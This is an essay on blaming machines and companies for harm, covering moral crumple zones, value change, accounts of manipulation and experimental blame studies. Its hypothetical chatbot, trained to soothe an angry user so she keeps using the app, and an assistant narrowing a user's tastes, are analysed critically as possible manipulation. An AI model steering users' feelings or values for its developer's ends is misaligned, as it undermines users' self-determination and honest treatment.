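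Altehenger and Menges accept the worry that blaming a machine can shield the company behind it, and they offer three replies. Sometimes the danger of shielding the company outweighs the reason to blame the machine, and then people should blame only the company. Sometimes nobody else is at fault, so blaming the machine shields no one. And sometimes blaming the machine is worthwhile anyway, as when a bystander wants to support a victim on the spot and the real culprit is absent.

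The reply that nobody else may be at fault is hard to act on, because people at the scene of a crash rarely know whether anyone is. The case of the absent culprit is in tension with the paper's own point that most blame happens when the culprit isn't there. A bystander can support an injured cyclist by cursing the company that sent the car out, even if nobody from the company is present.

However, people who blame a machine may also blame its makers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants who saw the AI as a leading cause of harm still tended to hold its developers causally responsible.

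The shield can also be a person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. This operator protects the technology's reputation instead, by taking the blame for actions they had limited control over.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of the cooling water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and had kept the plant running. Newspapers reported the cause as human error.

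The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, followed a similar course. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes where pilots mainly monitor the systems. The controls did not let either feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

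Elish sees the same pattern in the Herzberg case. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to hospitals, where a chatbot may recommend a dangerous drug and the nurse required to check its advice takes the blame for missing the error.

Elish chose three accidents to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they cannot show how often such zones form. Elish also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The operators had seen no sign of the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are likely to form right after a dramatic accident,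 before anyone has investigated.

This evidence is a problem for anyone who wants to keep people's responses exactly as they are. If the public quickly blames whoever was nearest, its anger needs correcting too. People could help by making a habit of waiting for the facts, and companies could help by no longer giving people jobs with all of the responsibility and little of the control.

### Changing one part of moral psychology

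Correcting where people direct blame is a smaller change than weakening their disposition to blame. In *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a reason to be wary of larger changes. He is replying to those who, like Persson and Savulescu, hope that biomedical moral enhancement could help humanity survive its own technology.

Moral judgement depends on many things, including sympathy, a sense of fairness and the ability to reason. Agar expects drugs or genetic changes to strengthen some of these and leave others much as they were. Sustained reflection usually improves people's judgement in a more balanced way. He argues that a lopsided enhancement is likely to make people worse at moral reasoning, and so to aggravate the threats it was meant to remove. For example, a treatment might greatly increase people's concern for total welfare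 but do nothing for their sense of what they owe to each individual. They might then sacrifice a minority without feeling guilty. Even a utilitarian who welcomed their greater concern for total welfare might be appalled by what it led them to do.

The argument partly applies to technology. A drug that dulled anger at machines would also change only one contributor. People who took it might be just as impressed by new gadgets and just as ready to trust experts, but less inclined to object when something went wrong. The case for fitting people to a technology is also weaker than the case for fitting them to a moral theory, because a theory is at least meant to describe what is right, while a product can succeed whether or not it's good for anyone.

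But Agar is arguing against biomedical change. Someone who thinks about an unforeseeable crash and decides that no one deserves blame for it has done the kind of reflecting he recommends. His argument therefore counts against treating the public's anger with a drug, but only weakly against arguing with the public about it.

### The sceptics' reply

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) disputes the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that blame does more good than harm. Sceptics about moral responsibility hold that nobody deserves blame simply for doing wrong, because nobody has the kind of control over their actions that this would require. Gogoshin takes up the sceptics' case against blame as a practice without relying on that theory.

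Research on people who misuse drugs suggests that blame makes it harder for them to change. Blame can also lead people to care about the wrong thing, as when a driver obeys the speed limit for fear of a fine, without thinking of the children crossing. Blame harms most those offenders from poor or troubled backgrounds, who are often least able to make amends and then face more blame for failing to.

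Gogoshin takes two examples of an alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller. On Waller's account, Toyota once fired assembly workers for mistakes, so they hid defects, and the company became notorious for bad cars. Later it thanked workers for reporting problems and looked for the causes in the production system, and its cars improved sharply. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors fell.

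Gogoshin argues that if people should hold each other responsible for the sake of safety, repair and reconciliation, then autonomous machines do not threaten much of value. The practice was flawed before they arrived. Gogoshin thinks the benefits people hope to gain from AI would amply justify drastic changes to current habits.

This is the best reply to those who want to protect blame, but the examples support only some of it. Toyota stopped blaming workers, but it also started investigating causes and gave workers a say, so its success doesn't show what ending blame achieved by itself. Toyota also had an interest in finding its own defects. A carmaker and the family of someone its car has killed have no such common interest. If Uber had promised not to punish backup drivers for lapses of attention, more of them might have reported how hard it was to stay alert. But if the public had promised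 not to blame Uber, the company would have had one less reason to act on those reports. The sceptics' point does apply to companies too, because a company that fears blame has a reason to hide what it knows.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns blame directed at the person whose behaviour is supposed to change, such as a drug user or a factory worker. It is less relevant to protest and solidarity, which are largely addressed to people other than the one being blamed. Gogoshin would reply that people can express both without anger. The philosopher Derk Pereboom recommends sorrow and disappointment in place of resentment. It is unclear whether a company would take a disappointed public as seriously as a furious one.

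Gogoshin also wants to change the machines, and argues that the people a system will affect should learn what it does and how often it fails, and should consent before anyone deploys it. So a sceptic and a defender of blame can support many of the same reforms while disagreeing about whether the public should stay angry.

### Machines and companies that can answer for harm

Some of these reforms are engineering changes. Elish reports that Google's driverless-car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not safely ask a person to take over in an emergency. A car that never asks a person to take over has no backup driver to take the blame. Uber's test car, a Volvo, had a simpler remedy available. Its built-in automatic braking might have stopped it in time, but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Where a job needs a human operator, the operator should have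 the information and authority to do it. Regulators could test how the person and the machine perform together, instead of certifying the machine alone.

Other reforms settle in advance who will answer for an accident. Gogoshin describes a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a sufficiently senior person should accept responsibility for everything a military robot does, even if they didn't cause it. The Gradient suggests strict liability for officers who order the use of such robots, much like the command rule that Danaher discussed. A volunteer has at least agreed to this, unlike General Yamashita, whom the Allies punished for crimes he may not have known about. But agreeing to be punished for an accident does not make anyone guilty of it. It seems fairer for the role to carry duties, such as resigning or paying, than a prison sentence.

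Compensation is easier to arrange. Lawmakers can impose strict liability, and List proposes that AI systems be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance so that victims are paid. Altehenger and Menges object that fines and compensation leave out blame, which is a large part of how people hold each other responsible. A rich company could treat the payments as a running cost and never admit wrongdoing.

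A proposal by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, which Gogoshin also describes, comes closer to what angry people usually ask for. Those who develop or use an AI system would take on a duty to answer for it. They would have to explain what happened, apologise, find out how the injured people were doing and take steps to prevent a repetition. They could owe all this even if they didn't deserve to suffer. Engineers could help by fitting each machine with an "ethical black box", a kind of flight recorder for the machine's decisions. Its log could show how a car came to ignore a pedestrian, but someone from the company would still have to explain why the company thought the risk was acceptable.

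Under such rules, Uber would have named a responsible executive before testing began. After the crash, that executive would have had to tell Herzberg's family why there was only one person in the car and why the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. This would not satisfy someone who wanted to see a culprit in prison, and if an investigation found no culprit, people themselves would have to give up that wish. The rules would also cost money and delay the introduction of driverless cars. If these cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, some people will die during the delay in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

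## The case for judging how the change is brought about

Defenders of blame and sceptics about it disagree over whether people should stay angry when a machine harms someone. Another view holds that legitimacy depends on how a change in people's responses comes about, and that neither changing those responses nor leaving them alone is right in itself. In a hypothetical case, two people in Tempe were furious with Uber in 2018 and no longer are. One read the NTSB's report, argued about it with her neighbours, and came to care more about safer testing than about punishment. The other relied on a news app whose owner had taken a carmaker's money to hide reports of crashes. Only the first had much say in how her response changed.

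### Daniel, Elsa and jazz

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online essays, Nora Ammann (2023) applies this view to AI. A value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about or judges right, rather than in factual belief. Ammann argues that developers must make sure their AI systems neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She made the same case at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, under the title *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

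The argument starts from the premise that human values can change. People come to care about different things as they age, and some experiences, such as having a child, change them in ways they could not have imagined. A critic could reply that people's deepest values stay fixed and that people only learn better ways to serve them. For example, someone who no longer wants a backup driver jailed may have wanted justice all along and changed her mind about what it requires. But even if the critic is right, her habits of blame have changed, and the way that change was brought about still matters.

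Ammann's next premise is that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. Daniel is bored by jazz and falls asleep at a concert a friend takes him to. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members venerate it too.

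There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so the difference between the two cases must lie in how the change happened. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government gets and uses its power, not whether its policies are good. She also looks at the process because a change in someone's values alters the standard by which they would judge the result. Daniel would once have called his new evenings dull and now thinks they are well spent, and it isn't obvious which judgment to trust. Elsa may be just as pleased with hers, which raises the separate question of whether later approval can justify a change.

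Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far people direct a change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then wore down her ability to leave. Ammann treats the case of a third character, Finley, as partly legitimate. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley jazz videos until Finley is obsessed with the music. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company chose the videos for its own profit, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing.

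Self-determination can't be the only test of whether a change in values is legitimate. Children don't choose the values their parents teach them, and adults pick up their friends' values without deciding to. Few people think all of this is illegitimate, and Ammann says she still needs to test the account on parenting and education. People also sometimes have good reason to begin a change they can't stop halfway, as when someone takes a vow to resist later temptation.

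The criterion also rules out some changes that would do a great deal of good. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She accepts this loss because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. Persson and Savulescu, who fear that a few malicious people could destroy civilisation, would probably not accept it.

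The last premise is that AI systems increasingly affect which value changes happen. A company that predicts what people will watch can improve its predictions by learning more about its users, or by steering them towards tastes that are easier to predict. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to steer its users "performative power". Ammann imagines an AI assistant that gets better at guessing what its user wants for dinner by narrowing his tastes to burgers and fries, which could happen even if its developer didn't intend it.

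### When preventing a change is wrong

Ammann argues that a person can also be wronged by losing the chance to change. If a government banned Daniel from concerts so that he would never come to like jazz, it would interfere with his freedom just as the cult interferes with Elsa's. Ammann therefore rejects the idea that AI systems should leave people's values exactly as they find them, even to avoid cases like Elsa's.

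She supports the claim with John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty. People have often been wrong about what is right or worth having, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. Anyone who wants this protection for themselves also has reason to want it for others.

Ammann thinks AI could obstruct change without anyone banning anything. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", which starts from the observation that people notice what they care about. When a school expresses its aims as grade averages, teachers and pupils pay attention to whatever raises grades. They pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which grades measure poorly, so they are less likely to notice what the grades leave out and may end up caring only about grades.

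An AI system can pursue such a measure harder than a person would. A manager reading job applications may find an unusual candidate and realise that she has been looking for the wrong qualities. If a program screens the applications using the firm's existing criteria, it will reject that candidate and the manager won't discover her mistake.

The same could happen with blame. City officials who judge a driverless-car trial by the number of complaints per thousand miles may stop noticing objections that the count leaves out, such as the Chandler woman's objection that nobody had asked whether she wanted to take part. An assistant that has learned that its user hates driverless cars could do the opposite damage by showing him only stories of crashes, which would keep him angry and make it harder for him to reconsider. Ammann would object to this too, even though the user's moral response would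 not have changed.

This duty must have some limit. Nobody owes Daniel a concert ticket, and an assistant that never happens to mention jazz has not wronged him. The complaint is much stronger when a system controls most of what a person sees and hides the alternatives.

### A chatbot that calms an angry user

People lose some control over a change in their values when somebody manipulates them, so judging how the change was brought about requires an account of manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares several that philosophers have offered. These accounts lead to different conclusions about the following case.

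A driverless car hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. At two in the morning his sister, Ana, tells a chatbot that she is furious with the company that runs the car and plans to start a campaign against it. The chatbot's developer has trained it to calm angry users because they tend to close the app. A notice on the screen reads, "This assistant helps you feel calmer." In a soft, slow voice, the chatbot tells Ana, correctly, that driverless cars in her city injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. It adds that her brother will need her to be calm tomorrow. Ana goes to bed no longer angry and never starts the campaign.

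**Hidden influence.** *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this account, the chatbot does not manipulate Ana, because she has read the notice, though it probably would without the notice. The philosopher Radim Belohrad looks instead for a hidden intention, and would reach a different verdict because the notice suggests that the developer cares about Ana's feelings, when the developer's real aim is to keep her using the app.

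Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The chatbot's remark about Ana's brother could work the same way. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Governments might then teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the companies that play them.

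Manipulation can be understood as influence that bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this means changing what people do without engaging their reasoning at all, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do. Ana listens, thinks and makes a decision, so the chatbot isn't manipulating her in this sense. On a looser reading, any influence that works by something other than reasons is manipulative. The soft voice would then be manipulative, because it gives her no information about the company. But so would a friend's arm around her shoulder or a smart suit at a job interview, and hardly anyone would call those manipulation.

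**Trickery.** Other philosophers think that manipulators trick people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that matters little. Everything the chatbot tells Ana is true, so on this view whether it manipulated her depends on what caused the crash. If the company had ignored warnings about the car's sensors, she had good reason to be angry, and the city's injury figures distracted her from that reason. If nobody could have prevented the crash, calm suits the facts, and telling her the same things is not manipulation.

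Supporters of this account disagree about whether manipulators must know that the reasons they offer are bad. Claudia Mills thinks so, while Jason Hanna thinks it is enough that the reasons are bad. A chatbot with no information about the sensors could therefore manipulate Ana on Hanna's version but not on Mills's.

**Exploiting weakness.** Joel Rudinow argued in 1978, in one of the earliest analyses of manipulation, that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Ana is exhausted and worried about her brother. If the chatbot mentions him because guilt will make her give in, it manipulates her, even when the notice and the figures are honest. Comforting someone who happens to be tired is different, because the comfort does not depend on her being too tired to resist.

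**Carelessness.** Klenk himself proposes that people manipulate when they try to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. The injury figures give Ana a reason to think better of driverless cars, but the chatbot is designed only to lower anger and would have told her a joke instead if jokes worked better. On Klenk's account, its reply is therefore manipulation, even if the company is blameless and Ana has every reason to be calm.

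A chatbot may not have intentions of any kind, so it may seem odd to accuse it of not caring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different messages and keeps those that make people buy or vote as its owner wants. It could end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human being, although nobody chose them. Some philosophers reply that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Alternatively, the developer may be at fault for taking too little care to prevent such tactics. This fits Ana's case well, because the developer chose the target and could have chosen another.

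Every account implies that it is wrong for a chatbot to hide its purpose and lie about the crash to exploit Ana's exhaustion. The accounts differ on milder cases, but Barnhill suggests that in practice people can often set the definition aside and ask whether a particular feature of the influence is objectionable. In Ana's case, the worst feature seems to be that the chatbot would have calmed her whether or not the company was at fault. Her campaign might have exposed the ignored warnings. A notice on the screen would not fix this, but the developer could train the chatbot to help her find out what happened, even when the answer would make her angrier.

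Most philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. If Ana had been about to drive to the company's depot with a hammer, a remark designed to make her feel guilty might have been justified, though it would still have been better to persuade her openly if there was time. Mills says manipulation is wrong because the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", which are useful if they work, whether or not they are good reasons.

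### No neutral technology

This approach seems to assume that people would develop their own values if others left them alone. The strongest challenge to it is that technology always influences people. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that every technology in use helps to shape what people do and how they see the world, whatever its designers intended. He calls this technological mediation.

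Verbeek builds on the work of Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who compared a device to a film script that directs its users. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a plastic cup prompts people to throw it away. Devices also change what people perceive. An infrared camera hides most of what the eye sees in a tree but can reveal whether the tree is healthy. The techno-moral changes that Danaher and Sætra catalogued come about partly through such effects.

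It follows that no design is neutral. An angry pedestrian has nobody to shout at if the driver's seat is empty, but can blame a human backup driver, who may have had little control. Ana's chatbot raises the same problem because it has to answer her in some tone, and a warm one may soothe her while a cold one may make her angrier.

The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis concluded in the 1990s that people should stop moralising at each other and build morality into their devices. A water-saving showerhead, for example, removes the need to tell people to take shorter showers. Critics replied that this would take away people's freedom and hand moral decisions to engineers. Verbeek answers that laws limit freedom too, and that few people think the law against murder offends human dignity. He takes the worry about engineers more seriously, because device designs, unlike laws, don't go through a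 parliament. But if societies refuse to discuss how devices influence people, engineers will make these decisions anyway, without any democratic control.

In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) argues that technology has shaped the standards by which people criticise it, so nobody can judge it from outside. He therefore criticises the idea of a "nudge", a small push towards a better choice that people remain free to ignore. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who invented the idea, rely on this freedom to opt out, but Verbeek thinks nobody can opt out of technological influence as a whole. In his view, designers do wrong by refusing to take responsibility for their influence, not simply by designing it.

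This is awkward for Ammann, because even Daniel relied on a friend, a concert hall and recorded music, all of which other people had arranged. But her criterion is whether people can notice an influence and do something about it, so influenced values can still meet it. Verbeek agrees that people can develop a critical awareness of what technologies do to them and shape their lives in response. Daniel could do this far better than Elsa.

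### A loss without persuasion

Any test of process faces a harder case when nobody persuades anybody and everyone chooses freely. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) describes such a case mathematically. In its model, people deal with strangers through AI agents and can choose between two kinds. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also cheat, or "defect". Each person can see which kind the other has chosen.

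The dealings take the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's illustration, two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6 and prefer it to the 5 they would get by cheating. But nobody can tell by looking which type a stranger is.

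Without moral AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks a share *p* of strangers will cooperate can expect a payoff of 6*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + 1 from defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile only if *p* is at least one half. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1.

Moral AI changes this, because a conditional cooperator who sees a moral AI knows that it is safe to cooperate. Suppose that nobody has adopted it yet and that a share *x* of the population are conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator who chooses moral AI gains 5 when the stranger is another conditional cooperator, since mutual cooperation worth 6 replaces mutual defection worth 1. They lose 1 when the stranger is selfish and cheats. They gain on average if 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, so *x* must be above one sixth. When *x* is between one sixth and one half, moral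 AI therefore produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

Selfish people never choose moral AI in this model, and they cheat those who do. If 30 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, slightly more than half of them adopt moral AI. The selfish then earn about 1.64 on average and the conditional cooperators about 1.10, not counting their extra satisfaction. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gradually becomes more common. They prove that the share of conditional cooperators then falls towards one sixth, and that the use of moral AI falls to zero. Without moral AI, both types would have earned 1 and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 30 per cent.

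The population ends up with fewer people who are willing to cooperate, even if no individual's values change. Ao and Wu distinguish this change in how many people of each type there are from an erosion of anyone's own morals. The accounts of manipulation give no grounds for objecting to this loss, because nobody hides anything and each person picks an AI knowing how it works.

This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real people, and it depends on the assumptions that people meet at random, deal with each other once and cannot walk away. In the same illustration, if each person could see the other's AI only half the time, the decline would stop at one third. If moral AI occasionally failed and let its user cheat, conditional cooperators would go on using it for longer and their share would fall slightly further.

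Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI makes the biggest difference. It allows a stable outcome in which both types choose moral AI, everyone earns 3 and the erosion stops. But Ao and Wu show that selfish people still do better in other possible outcomes, so the right to refuse helps only if enough people use it in the right way.

### Side effects and aimed influence

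The fact that every design influences people does not entitle a company to calm the public by choosing the design that makes them forgiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in reply to a defence of nudges. Jones is on a crowded subway car, on the way to a job interview, and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, but the crush does not entitle Jones to shove the rival out of the door just before it closes.

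The reply depends on the difference between an effect designers foresee and one they aim at. A carmaker may choose rounded headlamps because they light the road better, knowing that they also make the car look friendly. Another may choose the same headlamps so that pedestrians will be slower to blame the firm after a crash. One test is whether each firm would keep the headlamps if they turned out to have no effect on people's feelings. The first would, but the second would look for something else.

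A developer may aim to change people's responses through an AI's training rather than through any particular message. A chatbot trained to answer questions accurately will calm some users and anger others, but both are side effects. Ana's developer rewarded its chatbot for lowering anger, so the developer was aiming at her feelings even if nobody wrote the words she heard. Recommendation systems are harder to classify. Many pick the item a user is most likely to click on next, and any narrowing of taste is a by-product. But a system trained to keep people watching for months has an incentive to change what they want.

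Some researchers propose a stricter test, which compares a person's values with those they would have developed without the AI system. This test would catch many harmful changes, but it would also rule out good ones that people would never have made alone. The comparison is also hard to calculate, and Verbeek would add that a life without the system is not a neutral starting point, since other technologies would have shaped it.

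Designers remain responsible for side effects, especially those they could have foreseen. Verbeek asks them to assess these separately from the effects they intend. His example is a system that monitors people with a serious lung disease and advises them on exercise. The system may lead patients to think of themselves as ill all day, which nobody wants. The designers could let patients check their condition only twice a day and require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

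However, designers cannot foresee every effect of their work. Revolving doors, for example, were designed to keep out draughts but also kept out wheelchairs. To catch more of these effects, Verbeek recommends bringing together users, pressure groups and companies to consider how a design might influence people while it can still be changed.

Aimed influence has to meet a further condition because it is meant to change people in particular ways. To respect people's self-determination, its makers should let them see the aim, give them reasons to weigh and leave them able to refuse. The developers of a moral AI like the one in Ao and Wu's model would not be trying to make anyone selfish, so this condition would not count against them. But now that the risk of making people selfish is known, they would have a duty to consider it, and perhaps to build in a right to refuse.

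A consequentialist will object, correctly, that a side effect on millions of people can do more harm than a deliberate trick on one. The distinction between deliberate tricks and side effects still explains why Ana has a complaint against her developer that she would not have against a company whose honest answers happened to calm her.

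## Evidence on what blame responds to when a machine causes harm

People who want to calm public anger at machines often think the anger is misplaced, while people who want to keep it think it responds to something that matters. Psychologists have tested this mostly with short stories about crashes, scams and war crimes, changing one detail, such as who was in control, to see whether blame changes too. If people blame a company more when it could have prevented a death, calming them would remove useful pressure on the company. If they are just as angry when nobody could have prevented the death, Kraaijeveld's advice to let go of retribution is easier to defend.

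### Control and foresight

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports a study in which nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States read versions of a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had picked the method, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. The ratings barely changed when the AI had also chosen the goal.

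Participants seem to have based blame on who decided to do the harmful thing, but they also judged people and machines differently. An AI that hacked on a person's orders received a blame score of 47, while a person who hacked on an AI's orders received about 87. Participants may have blamed the AI less because they assumed it could not have refused.

Another version added the AI's developer, a company that had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants thought the developer was better placed than the malicious user to foresee the harm, but they still blamed the user more.

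Control also mattered in a 2026 experiment about a legal decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports that as the AI's part in the decision grew, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. This is weaker evidence than the large effect suggests, because the stories described how much authority the human had, and participants may partly have repeated what they had just read.

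Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, compared the blame people assigned with their own view of the facts. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a scam that used a cloned voice, or an AI that deleted a firm's files. Participants first judged which parties had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. They then divided the fault among the parties in percentages.

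When parties had caused harm unintentionally, participants assigned at least as much fault to those with more duty and ability to prevent it as to those with less in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. But when two parties had the same duty and ability, participants gave them similar shares only 37 per cent of the time. Participants were fairly consistent about who was more at fault, but much less consistent about the size of the difference. Answering the questions before assigning fault may also have prompted them to be consistent.

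There is less evidence that people respond to a company's pursuit of profit. In the hacking story, participants judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored a known danger to beat its competitors or had failed to run the tests. The two versions also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the profit motive. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but did not simply blame them for being wealthy. People may expect more care from a company without objecting to its making money.

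Most of these participants risked nothing by blaming somebody. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) made punishment cost real money. They recruited 633 Americans to judge people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some of the people being judged had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. A judge could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and each point took three from the person judged.

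Judges spent an average of 5.4 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.3 on someone who had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 on someone who had ignored generous advice. Punishment did not detectably differ between advice from a person and advice from the AI, although judges said a human adviser carried slightly more of the responsibility than an AI adviser. Judges could not punish the adviser, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have preferred to.

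### When a person and a machine both fail

In 2017, before Herzberg's death, Awad, Levine and colleagues studied crashes in which a human and a car both fail (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018). They asked 1,565 Americans about cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. The standby driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death and how far each had caused it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

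When only the standby driver was at fault, for swerving into a pedestrian, participants blamed a machine almost as much as a human. In the first study, they rated the machine's blame at 84 out of 100 and the human's at 87. When both drivers failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the human. They gave the car 57 and the human 73 when the car was the main driver, and the car 53 and the human 78 when the human was.

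The car got a lower score only when its partner was human. When machines filled both roles and made the same mistake, each got about 68. Human drivers got roughly the same score whether their partner was a person or a machine, so blame did not simply shift from the car to the human. Participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference either. The difference disappeared in a further study of 973 people, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

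Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let carmakers off too lightly after such crashes. They pointed to the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when news outlets spread an unsupported rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber also fits the pattern, although one prosecutor's decision is weak evidence of public opinion.

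Later research on this finding is mixed. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites the finding and a study by Copp and colleagues as evidence that people sometimes blame a human more than a self-driving car when the human oversees it or shares control. But Nguyen and colleagues note that Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. In the hacking story, too, participants blamed the AI more than a user who had only asked for money. People may blame the machine less than the human only when the two share the driving and both make mistakes.

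People may blame a vehicle's crew even when the crew has little control over it. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a routine journey, 21 of the 34 held the crew mainly responsible, and eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For a crash on an emergency run, the numbers were 19 and nine.

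The survey is very small, but the respondents were talking about people in their own position, so they had no obvious motive to find a scapegoat. They may think that professionals are responsible for their vehicle no matter what is driving it, a view about duty that need not involve any mistake about who was in control. That view would also make it easy for a manufacturer to let the crew take the blame, putting them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. One respondent saw this danger and would refuse to use automated driving if the driver might be held responsible for a crash.

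### Blame that lands on the machine

Danaher predicted that people would want a culprit even when nobody deserved blame. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a case based on Sparrow's work on autonomous weapons. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends out a combat aircraft, whose pilot then bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was human, and for others it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

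Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average rated its moral responsibility above the middle of a seven-point scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average responsibility across the general and the pilot was about the same whether the pilot was an AI or a human. The pattern was similar in all three countries, although in Japan the AI's rating was not clearly above the middle of the scale.

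Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's psychological claim seems to be right. If ordinary people agreed with philosophers who think nobody is responsible in such a case, their ratings should have been near the bottom of the scale. However, the questions were about responsibility, and people can hold someone responsible without wanting them to suffer. Participants may also have had a good reason to blame the general more, if they thought he should have foreseen what an autonomous weapon might do.

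Researchers have had less success measuring the wish to punish a machine. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021), Lee, Ruijten and colleagues had a small humanoid robot confess that it had let a runaway train kill four miners when it could have diverted the train and killed one. In two online studies, average blame on a seven-point scale was 3.1 among 108 Americans and 2.6 among 106 Dutch people. Average punishment was 2.6 among the Americans and 2.2 among the Dutch.

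Participants blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it, despite the paper's title. The title reflects statistical models in which participants' views of the robot's mind helped predict punishment but not blame. When another 106 people met the robot in a laboratory, their views of its mind predicted neither. The story was also a poor test of how people react to wrongdoing, since most of the online participants would not have diverted the train themselves.

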